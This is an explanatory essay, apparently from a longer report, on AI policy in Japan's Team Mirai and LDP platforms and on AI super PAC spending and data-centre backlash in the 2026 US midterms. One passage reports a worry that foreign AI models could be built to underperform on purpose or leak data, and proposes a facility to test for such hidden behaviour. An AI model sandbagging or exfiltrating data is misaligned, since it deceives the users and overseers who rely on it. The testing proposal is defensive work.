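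Most of Team Mirai's industrial policy is about getting companies to adopt AI. Fewer than a fifth of Japanese companies were using generative AI in mid-2024, according to a survey the party cites in *政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版 産業編*, its chapter on industry. The party would give companies, especially small ones, tax relief on AI equipment, software and training, help a million people a year to retrain, and create zones where companies could try out driverless vehicles. It would also support Japanese developers of large language models. But ¥300 billion (about $2 billion) is less than a leading American company can spend on one data centre, so the money would not bring the next frontier model much closer.

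Team Mirai bases its case for funding science on Japan's decline in research. Its chapter on science, *政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版 科学技術編*, notes that Japan fell from fourth to thirteenth in the world for highly cited papers in 20 years. The share of working time that university staff spent on research fell from 46.5% in 2002 to 32.9% in 2018. The party would raise the basic grants to national universities to ¥1.28 trillion, use AI to cut paperwork, and fund some researchers for up to seven years on topics they choose. It expects AGI to arrive but does not propose a project to build it. It would spread the money across fields such as robotics, lasers and regenerative medicine because nobody knows which breakthrough will follow AI.

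For the 2026 election, the party again prioritized AI, robotics and self-driving vehicles. It also adopted the goal of an "AI-driven state", which it hoped would strengthen Japan's diplomacy.

### Two futures with AGI

Team Mirai wants the government to stop planning only for gradual change. Anno said in an interview that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more (News On Japan, *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*). In its economic chapter, the party sketches two scenarios for the arrival of AGI and suggests planning a response to each.

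In the first scenario, AGI ends the labour shortage and the economy grows. Tax revenue rises sharply, but most of the gains go to a few people. The government would then consider a much wider safety net, possibly including a basic income.

In the second, office workers who fear for their jobs stop spending. Falling demand destabilises the banks, countries retreat into rival trading blocs, and society divides. The government would respond with emergency lending and public spending, and would work with other countries to control AI technology.

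These scenarios make the party's tax policy more coherent than it first appears. Employers and workers pay social insurance premiums on wages, so if AGI shifted income from workers to the owners of machines, the money for pensions and healthcare would shrink just when more people needed help. Consumption tax applies to what people spend, whatever the source of their income. A country that relied more on consumption tax and less on premiums would be better prepared for the first scenario, but not for the second, in which spending would collapse too.

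Both scenarios are about the economy, and neither involves AI helping someone design a pathogen or escaping human control. The promise to control the technology comes closest to a policy on catastrophic risk, but the party would act on it only after a financial crisis had begun. AI safety appears once in the chapter on industry, as a field where Japan should help write international rules so that its companies can compete. The chapters on the economy, industry and science contain no plan for a frontier AI regulator or compulsory safety tests.

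### Democracy by means of technology

Team Mirai does not call itself techno-progressive, but it comes closest to that position in its plans for democracy itself.

*政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版 全体版*, the full version of the party's manifesto, describes software that would collect opinions from social media and public consultations, sort them by argument and help citizens debate them online. People would still make the final political decisions. The party's model is Join, a Taiwanese website where any proposal that attracts 5,000 supporters within 60 days gets a formal answer from the government. Of about 10,000 proposals, about 350 reached that threshold and about 170 changed policy.

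The party has already built some of these tools. Its engineers publish their code for anyone to use, and Komeito, a much older party, has adopted their fact-checking system. Another tool tracks political donations and spending. In *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, the security expert Bruce Schneier describes an AI interviewer that answers voters' questions and challenges their thinking. In *Team Mirai and Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) complain that very few American politicians use AI to listen to the public.

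People who talk to a chatbot interviewer may not be typical voters. By February 2026 the party's chatbot had received almost 6,200 suggestions, or about one for every 600 people who voted for its list. A party that treated these suggestions as public opinion would give extra weight to people who are comfortable with chatbots and have time to use them, even if its software sorted the suggestions fairly.

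A more basic difficulty is that Team Mirai offers democracy through technology, while techno-progressives also want democratic control over technology. Letting citizens comment on a bill through an AI system doesn't give them a say in what that system's developer builds next. The party could use its tools to involve the public in decisions about AI, for example by asking how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable, but its manifesto concentrates on domestic legislation.

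Team Mirai is moderately techno-progressive on sharing the gains from AI. It would notify people automatically about benefits they may be entitled to, remove the income limits on disability support and raise care workers' pay. Its largest measure, the cut in premiums, benefits people with jobs the most. It would consider a basic income only if AGI arrives. The manifesto gives nobody the power to delay or stop a model, so its position on frontier models amounts to unconditional acceleration.

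### The governing party's version

In May 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which leads the government, also made the "AI-driven state" a national goal. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) proposes rebuilding industry, government and daily life on the assumption that AI agents will do much of the work. Like Team Mirai, the LDP expects the change to leave some people worse off. It promises retraining and stronger safety nets for those who lose their jobs or whose pay falls.

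The LDP paper rejects the choice between stricter and looser regulation. It argues that regulation alone can't guarantee safety, and proposes combining rules with public education and technical controls such as model audits and evaluations. These measures are sensible for a hospital or a bank that uses AI. But they would do little about a dangerous frontier model unless someone could act on a bad evaluation, and Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines and gives officials no power to block a model.

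The government followed in July with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The plan puts adoption first, on the theory that using AI will produce the data and the demand for Japanese developers to build more of it. About 180,000 government employees already have access to a system called GENAI. Ministers admit that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment.

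The plan warns that AI agents could find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them without human direction. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in a video message to the AI Impact Summit that February. But one of the plan's principles is to treat policy as a "perpetual beta" that officials keep testing and correcting, an approach that suits harms a society can repair but not a catastrophe.

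Japan's government projects that faster AI adoption will add only 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. After ten years, that would make the economy about 2% larger, compared with up to 16% in the estimate British ministers used.

The two parties also agree that Japan should focus on robots and industry-specific AI. Masaaki Taira, an LDP politician who has worked with Anno on AI and democracy, explains why in Ishii's *AIが変える日本の安全保障* (2026). He sees little chance of beating models like Google's Gemini in direct competition, but thinks Japan has better data from factories, hospitals and machines. He also worries about dependence on America. He says Japan could survive for months without oil imports, but if Washington ordered Anthropic to switch off a model, Japanese users would lose it at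 once. The American government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026.

Taira's caution is in some tension with one target in his party's paper. The LDP wants the economy ministry to establish, by 2027, a platform for AI agents that matches the world's top models on a general index of AI performance. The programme behind it has a 2026 budget of ¥387 billion, more than Team Mirai would spend on data centres. If the programme succeeded, Japan would have its own frontier developer to regulate.

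### Why the parties agree on speed

The labour shortage is the main reason Japanese politicians give for moving quickly on AI. Japan had 87 million people aged 15 to 64 in 1995 and about 74 million in 2024, and official projections put the number at 62 million by 2040. If the same share of them work, output per worker will have to rise by about 1.1% a year just to keep the economy from shrinking. A promise that machines will do more of the work therefore sounds less threatening than it would in a country with high unemployment. The government forecasts, however, that AI would supply only about a fifth of the productivity growth Japan needs.

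The labour shortage also doesn't protect every worker. In 2025 Japanese job centres had more than three openings for each person looking for care work, but fewer than one for every two people looking for general office work. Current AI is much better at office work than at care work, so it could put clerks out of work while care homes still can't find staff. This is one reason both parties are interested in robots and retraining.

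Anno told the New York Times that "Japanese people do not fear AI", in an article that The Star republished as *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026). He thinks they associate it more with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from a comic, than with the Terminator. Surveys partly support him. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, about three in ten Japanese people were more worried than excited about AI in daily life, compared with half of Americans. But in an earlier KPMG survey, about three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted regulation of AI, and only about one in eight thought existing rules made it safe to use. Japanese parties have little reason to compete for voters who want regulation as long as few of them choose a party on this issue.

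Japan also has no company at the frontier. When its politicians talk about speeding up AI, they mostly mean getting firms and ministries to use models that others have built. The strongest arguments for slowing down concern the training of new frontier models, which happens in America and China, so a Japanese voter could accept all those arguments and still want the tax office to use a chatbot. Japan could, however, require safety tests before a foreign company sold a model there, and its ministries could start by refusing to buy models that independent experts had not examined.

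### What the votes were for

Team Mirai's votes are weak evidence that Japanese people want faster AI, because voters could have chosen the party for other reasons. In the official bulletin for the July 2025 election, it promised growth through AI as well as transparent political accounts, help for parents, lower premiums and simpler public services. It also advertised that its candidates came from outside politics and took no corporate donations.

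Team Mirai's most distinctive position in February 2026 was to keep the consumption tax on food, which other parties wanted to suspend. The Star reports that analysts thought this position critical to the party's success. The political consultant Tobias Harris suggested that voters liked its "neither left nor right" approach to solving problems.

A comparison of the two elections supports the analysts. Team Mirai's AI policies changed little between July 2025 and February 2026, but its list vote grew two and a half times. The LDP had also opposed cutting the consumption tax in 2025, but by February it was promising to consider suspending the tax on food, so people who thought the cut irresponsible had almost no other party to vote for. Novelty can't easily explain the increase, because the party was newer in 2025. But Anno had become better known after six months in parliament, so some of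 the growth may have come from voters who had not heard of him before.

Lower premiums probably explain less of Team Mirai's support. The Japan Innovation Party, now the LDP's coalition partner, had promised in *政権公約 2025 基幹政策（コア・ポリシー）* (2025) to cut them by ¥60,000 a year for each person of working age, so voters who cared only about premiums could choose a larger party. According to exit polls, Team Mirai did best among city dwellers in their forties and fifties. Many of them pay high premiums and work in offices that are starting to use AI, so the age pattern fits several explanations.

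Team Mirai's 2.6% in July 2025 is a better guide to the appeal of a technology party than its 6.66% the following February, but it still reflects support for the party's whole programme. To isolate support for the AI policy, a pollster would have to ask its voters whether they would still have chosen Team Mirai if it had promised to slow AI down.

### Influence in parliament

Team Mirai cooperates with the government case by case. In December 2025 it voted for an extra budget after the LDP agreed to some of its ideas on digital government. The ruling coalition lacks a majority in the upper house, and Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* reports a view that the coalition is using the party to pass its bills. Anno holds Team Mirai's only upper house seat, so he has one vote to bargain with. Because Team Mirai agrees with the government about AI, it also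 gives up little by cooperating and can ask for other things in return.

At its first convention, in July 2026, the party decided to run only a limited number of candidates in the spring 2027 local elections and to build a record by sponsoring bills with other parties. It has kept its promise to be open about its work. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* (2026) reports that the party published 77 targets for the last three months of the year. By 30 October it had met four and judged 44 to be on course. Voters can check whether the party does what it planned, though the party chooses the targets and assesses its own results.

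Anno began to talk more about danger in the autumn, after a series of cyberattacks on Japanese companies, local governments and infrastructure. In October he warned that AI models with strong hacking abilities were spreading and that Japan had to respond quickly, according to ITmedia AI＋'s *チームみらい安野氏「サイバー攻撃能力の高いAIモデルが拡散」* (2026). In a video interview later that month, Toyo Keizai Online's *【チームみらい・安野氏に聞く】サイバー攻撃「新型AI」の猛威はこれから* (2026), he discussed the attacks, the low pay of public cybersecurity specialists and the possibility of planned shutdowns.

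On 23 October the party sent proposals to the Digital Agency, the ministry responsible for government technology. HeadTopics' *チームみらい安野氏、国産AIセキュリティ必要性を強調* reports that the party wants the government to support a Japanese AI model for cybersecurity, and to provide computing power and a facility for testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anno thinks Japan needs foreign models for its defence, but fears that their developers could have designed them to perform badly on purpose or leak data, even when they run on Japanese servers.

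This is defensive acceleration, and it has the usual weakness: a model good at finding flaws in software can also help an attacker. The testing facility is the more promising of the two parts, since hidden bad behaviour is among the things safety researchers most want to detect. The facility would bring Team Mirai closer to the techno-progressive bargain if a failed test could keep a model out of Japan's ministries and power companies.

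## The 2026 US midterm elections

Two American political networks that disagree about regulating AI spent more than $100 million on the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of the winners had campaigned against data centres or the technology industry. They talked mainly about electricity bills, jobs and corporate power, and a voter can care about all of these without wanting AI development to slow down.

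### The two networks

Both networks work through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million from Silicon Valley. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have each given it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have given another $25 million, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

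Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that would override state AI laws. It doesn't require candidates to oppose every rule. The three Democrats it endorsed in May had all said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Public First formed a few months later to counter it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the group's priorities, which include more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips, and no pre-emption of state laws without a strong federal standard. The group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News reported. Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use Anthropic's money to influence any candidate's election. The restriction has a limited effect,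 because Anthropic's money can pay for policy work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

Neither network campaigns for slower AI. Bloomberg, in a report republished by NDTV Profit, describes both as unabashed promoters of the technology. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation in February, it began with the enormous benefits it expected for science and medicine, then turned to the risks. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but only after the networks had fought their most expensive races.

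Both sides also have commercial reasons for their positions. Lighter rules would lower costs for the AI companies in which Andreessen and Horowitz have invested. Anthropic might gain from stricter rules if they required its competitors to take precautions it already takes. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, describes the contest as one part of the AI industry against another. Public First is closer to the techno-progressives on regulation, but Axios does not list sharing the profits of AI among the group's priorities.

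### Why the win rates can't be compared

Bloomberg's figures, from the days after the vote, seem to favour Leading the Future.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own count) |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. If a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance, it can expect about 43 victories (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5) even if its money changes nothing. So Leading the Future's 41 victories could have happened without its support.

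The journalist Molly White, who tracks the industry's election spending, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), she explains that small donations to near-certain winners buy or reward loyalty and improve a group's win record. The cryptocurrency industry did the same in 2024, when 82% of the candidates endorsed by one of its advocacy groups already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

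By the middle of the year, Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only one, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. Several Republicans it supported then lost to Democrats in November, including Rhett Marques of Alabama. The network had spent $960,000 supporting Marques in his primary. Its final win rate of 59% therefore partly reflects a bad year for Republicans.

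A fair comparison would need an estimate of each candidate's chances before the spending. It would also need to track what the winners do in office, because they don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

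### Why the spending totals differ

The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million, but White's tracker counts only $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker's figure seems to be lower mainly because it covers direct spending on congressional races, while the networks also do other things. For example, it would not include the $2 million for Donalds, who was running for governor.

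Public First's own figure of $63 million is the furthest from the public records. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal filings to put the two networks' spending on primaries at $50.7 million. Leading the Future accounted for $27.4 million of this, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. Public First had spent another $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October, so the filings account for only about $24 million of its $63 million. It gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting the California state senator Scott Wiener, and the rest may include policy advertising by its nonprofit, late spending and overheads.

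Leading the Future's fundraising figures have a similar gap. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It has reportedly spent at least $54 million and has just over $20 million left. Bloomberg describes the $140 million as "committed", so the group may never have received some of it. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

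### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight between the networks was the 23 June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future chose him as its first target and spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, or $13.2 million by a count based on federal filings.

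Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35%. The advertisements against Bores would have had to persuade about one voter in 50 to switch from him to Lasher to change the result. That is possible, but Lasher also had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who backed a super PAC that spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Some observers thought the attacks had actually helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry.

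Leading the Future may not have gained a friendlier congressman either, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The network's larger aim in attacking Bores was to discourage other politicians from regulating AI. It borrowed this strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. The strategy works only if politicians believe that the money caused the defeat, and Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had warned in April that attacking Bores would not convince them (Leicht, *Failing the Future*). He argued that even if Bores lost, people would disagree about the reason, and a moderate politician might conclude that a quarrel with Leading the Future brings free publicity and money from its opponents.

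Much of that happened. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at the attacks (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself from it in October. Carson had told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing destruction if they even discussed AI policy. Public First gave them some reason to be less afraid by outspending Leading the Future, even though its candidate lost.

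### South Carolina's Senate race

Both networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two committees supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. They were American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, and Building the Future, a closely linked group that promotes data centres.

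White's article puts their spending at $4.1 million, but her tracker showed $4.8 million later the same day, possibly because of late filings. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives a little over $2 million, but it counts only American Mission.

Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier. Graham lost despite the money, but it's less clear that her association with data centres defeated her. Kansas, which Trump had won by 16 points, also elected a Democratic senator, though AI groups had spent only $81,000 there. Andrews also campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection of children online, issues that have little to do with frontier models.

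### Two authors of AI laws go to Congress

Public First could claim two victories in House races, those of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write major state AI laws in California and Colorado. They will bring knowledge of how to draft such laws to a Congress that has passed very few.

Rutinel's victory is a better test than Wiener's race of whether regulating AI loses a candidate votes. Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win and many voters work in technology. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign and beat a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in a closely divided district. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary, and Public First's network later spent $600,000 against Evans. But Evans had won by less than one percentage point in 2024, so a small national swing towards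 the Democrats would have been enough to defeat him.

The two men's laws also address different dangers. Wiener wrote California's frontier AI law, which is mainly about catastrophic risk. The Colorado law that Rutinel worked on, since weakened, was about discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Anyone who voted for Rutinel because of his record was therefore supporting AI regulation, but mostly of the systems that employers and banks already use.

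### Bills, jobs and billionaires

Democratic candidates mostly talked about who pays for AI and who profits from it. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after his campaign attacked the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, over tax breaks for data-centre developers. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin quote the president of Climate Power, an advocacy group, who says data centres came to define affordability for many people. This framing was effective with voters who didn't follow AI, because they could see the data centres and their electricity bills.

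Jobs were a second theme. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years learning a trade that AI would then take over. He admitted afterwards that his side had no robust answer. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Mamo suggested retraining and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but recognized that officials would struggle to tell when automation had caused a layoff.

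The party's left focused on corporate power. Shortly before the election, House progressives introduced a resolution opposing any bailout of AI companies if their investments collapsed. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, interpreted the results as a revolt against "tech oligarchs". This language appeals to people who dislike billionaires, whatever they think of AI, but it leaves open what a government should do with the technology once it has restrained the owners.

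Catherine Bracy, who runs the campaign group TechEquity, thinks the left has trouble with that question. In *The Critics are Right* (Bracy), she complains that many of her colleagues dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, and that those who take it seriously speak in abstractions such as "surveillance capitalism". She also says they have no story about what AI could be if society handled it well. James Hughes has tried to supply one based on public ownership and a dividend, but the 2026 campaigns were much better at naming opponents than at describing a future with AI that people might want.

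### Stopping data centres and slowing frontier AI

Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, promised to halt data centre construction. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia, made the same promise during at least part of her campaign, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Bernie Sanders had already proposed nationwide restrictions. Such a halt might slow frontier research as a side effect, but it is a clumsy way to do so.

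Texas is due to provide about a quarter of the new American data-centre capacity planned by 2030. If a moratorium there reduced the computing power available for developers' largest training runs by a quarter, and that power otherwise grew fourfold a year, they would fall behind by about two and a half months (ln(1/0.75)/ln 4 of a year). The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could build in other states or move existing chips from serving customers to research.

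People's stated reasons for opposing data centres also have little to do with catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed construction in their communities. In their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry, and this group includes people who worry about scams or surveillance rather than extinction.

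A developer could satisfy many of these objections by supplying its own clean power, using less water and paying more local tax, but the model trained in the data centre would carry the same dangers. A law requiring safety tests before release wouldn't reduce the neighbours' electricity bills. Politicians could pass both measures, but passing one doesn't make the other more likely to pass.

Some candidates raised the risk of an AI catastrophe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who easily won re-election, said in his victory speech that technology leaders build bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. His remark combined catastrophic risk with resentment of the rich, so his victory doesn't show which of the two persuaded voters.

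### What voters told pollsters

In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Many news reports quoted the combined 56%. A subheading in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) presents this result as a majority calling data centres a top issue. Two-thirds of those polled expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

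But the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any issue listed. Before the election, most voters in Wisconsin opposed data centres, but voters there also ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue.

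The polls can all be right because they measured different things. A voter can call prices, corruption, healthcare and data centres major factors, but can name only one as the most important. People who blame data centres for expensive electricity may choose "cost of living". The 56% figure therefore overstates how many votes AI decided, and the 1% figure probably understates it.

A low ranking also doesn't mean voters are indifferent. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In focus groups he ran, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, explained that data centres support services like Netflix and satellite navigation. Some participants replied that these already worked fine and asked why anybody needed more data centres. Marc Andreessen had struggled to answer much the same question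 from Joe Rogan.

Climate Power said its exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Polls from campaigners need more caution, and Climate Power wants politicians to take up the issue. An advantage on an issue also doesn't show how many people changed their vote over it.

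Ballot measures are firmer evidence because people were making an actual decision. Opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centres and other large projects. Other trackers have slightly different totals because they include different measures. These places aren't typical, since opponents usually get a measure onto the ballot where they are already well organised, but the exit polls also found majority opposition nationally.

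None of these questions asks whether frontier research should slow down. A 2025 Gallup poll comes closest, with 80% of Americans supporting AI safety even if it meant slower development of AI's capabilities. But "safety" can mean anything from protecting children to preventing human extinction, and the question didn't mention that slower development might delay cures or give China the lead.

### A national swing

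Democrats gained almost everywhere in 2026, which makes it hard to tell how much AI affected the results. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy were voters' main concerns. In competitive races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including some who favoured stricter AI rules.

The results of three House races can be predicted from the candidates' parties but not from their positions on AI regulation. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. The Republicans that Leading the Future backed in Montana and North Carolina, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout, both conceded to Democrats.

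The August survey offers some evidence that data centres mattered. Among people who opposed them, 48% planned to vote for the local Democrat in the House election and 25% for the Republican. Existing party loyalties must explain part of this gap, since 76% of Democrats opposed data centres and only 52% of Republicans did. If the sample had equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans, the opponents would have been 39% Democrats and 27% Republicans, regardless of the candidates' policies.

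The link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. That makes a causal effect more plausible, but the influence could also run the other way. Trump loudly supported data centres, and people who had turned against him may have turned against data centres for that reason.

Judging by Cygnal's 1%, the effect might have been small. If 1% of the electorate had switched from Republican to Democrat because of AI, the margin would have moved by two points. That could decide a very close race, but Andrews won by more than four. The effect would be larger if many of those who mentioned the cost of living were thinking of data centres. A better study would check whether Republicans lost more ground in places with proposed data centres than in similar places without them.

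### Republicans after the defeat

Republicans disagree about what went wrong. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, who said the message of beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to. This is awkward for the administration, which justifies its AI programme mainly as a way to beat China. An unnamed Republican strategist blamed the party's failure to explain how its policies would help ordinary Americans.

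If the problem was the message, Republicans can keep the policy and explain its benefits better. If voters disliked the policy itself, the party would have to attach conditions to it, such as the protection from higher electricity bills that Senator Shelley Moore Capito had already supported. Republicans could accept either explanation without supporting safety rules for frontier models, because neither concerns those models.

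Changing sides late doesn't seem to have helped Governor Greg Abbott of Texas. He once wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only", and Abbott lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and he won. The results again followed party, so they don't show whether Abbott should have changed his position sooner or kept it.

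Trump has not changed course. Days after the vote, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. Penalties would keep construction and its tax revenue in the country, but they would also bring more data centres to the voters who had just rejected them.

Leicht had advised supporters of acceleration to do nearly the opposite. He thought they should use the period after the midterms to pass a broader law, with help for workers and outside oversight of AI companies, so that moderates would have something to defend in the 2028 presidential primaries. His argument is about political survival and would appeal even to someone who thinks the risks are small. He says a pro-technology politician who offers only to delay regulation will have no answer when a rival proposes pausing AI development. Leading the Future intends to keep spending through 2028 but hasn't adopted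 his plan.

### What Democrats propose to do

After the vote, Democrats first promised to investigate and restrain AI companies. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, said protecting "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the new majority. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests. Hearings could uncover safety problems that companies have kept quiet, but they can't stop a company from releasing a model.

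The party hasn't settled on a position on data centres. Mamo opposes a national ban because some regions want the investment, while Hinojosa and Sanders support a halt in some form. The party is more united on leaving states free to regulate AI, which Lori Trahan's proposed change to the FRONTIER Act would do.

Passing a law will be much harder than blocking one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Some Republicans might help. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. But Democrats don't need Republican votes to block the pre-emption that Leading the Future wants. If the two parties can't agree, the state laws that Wiener and Bores wrote will stay in force unless a court strikes them down.
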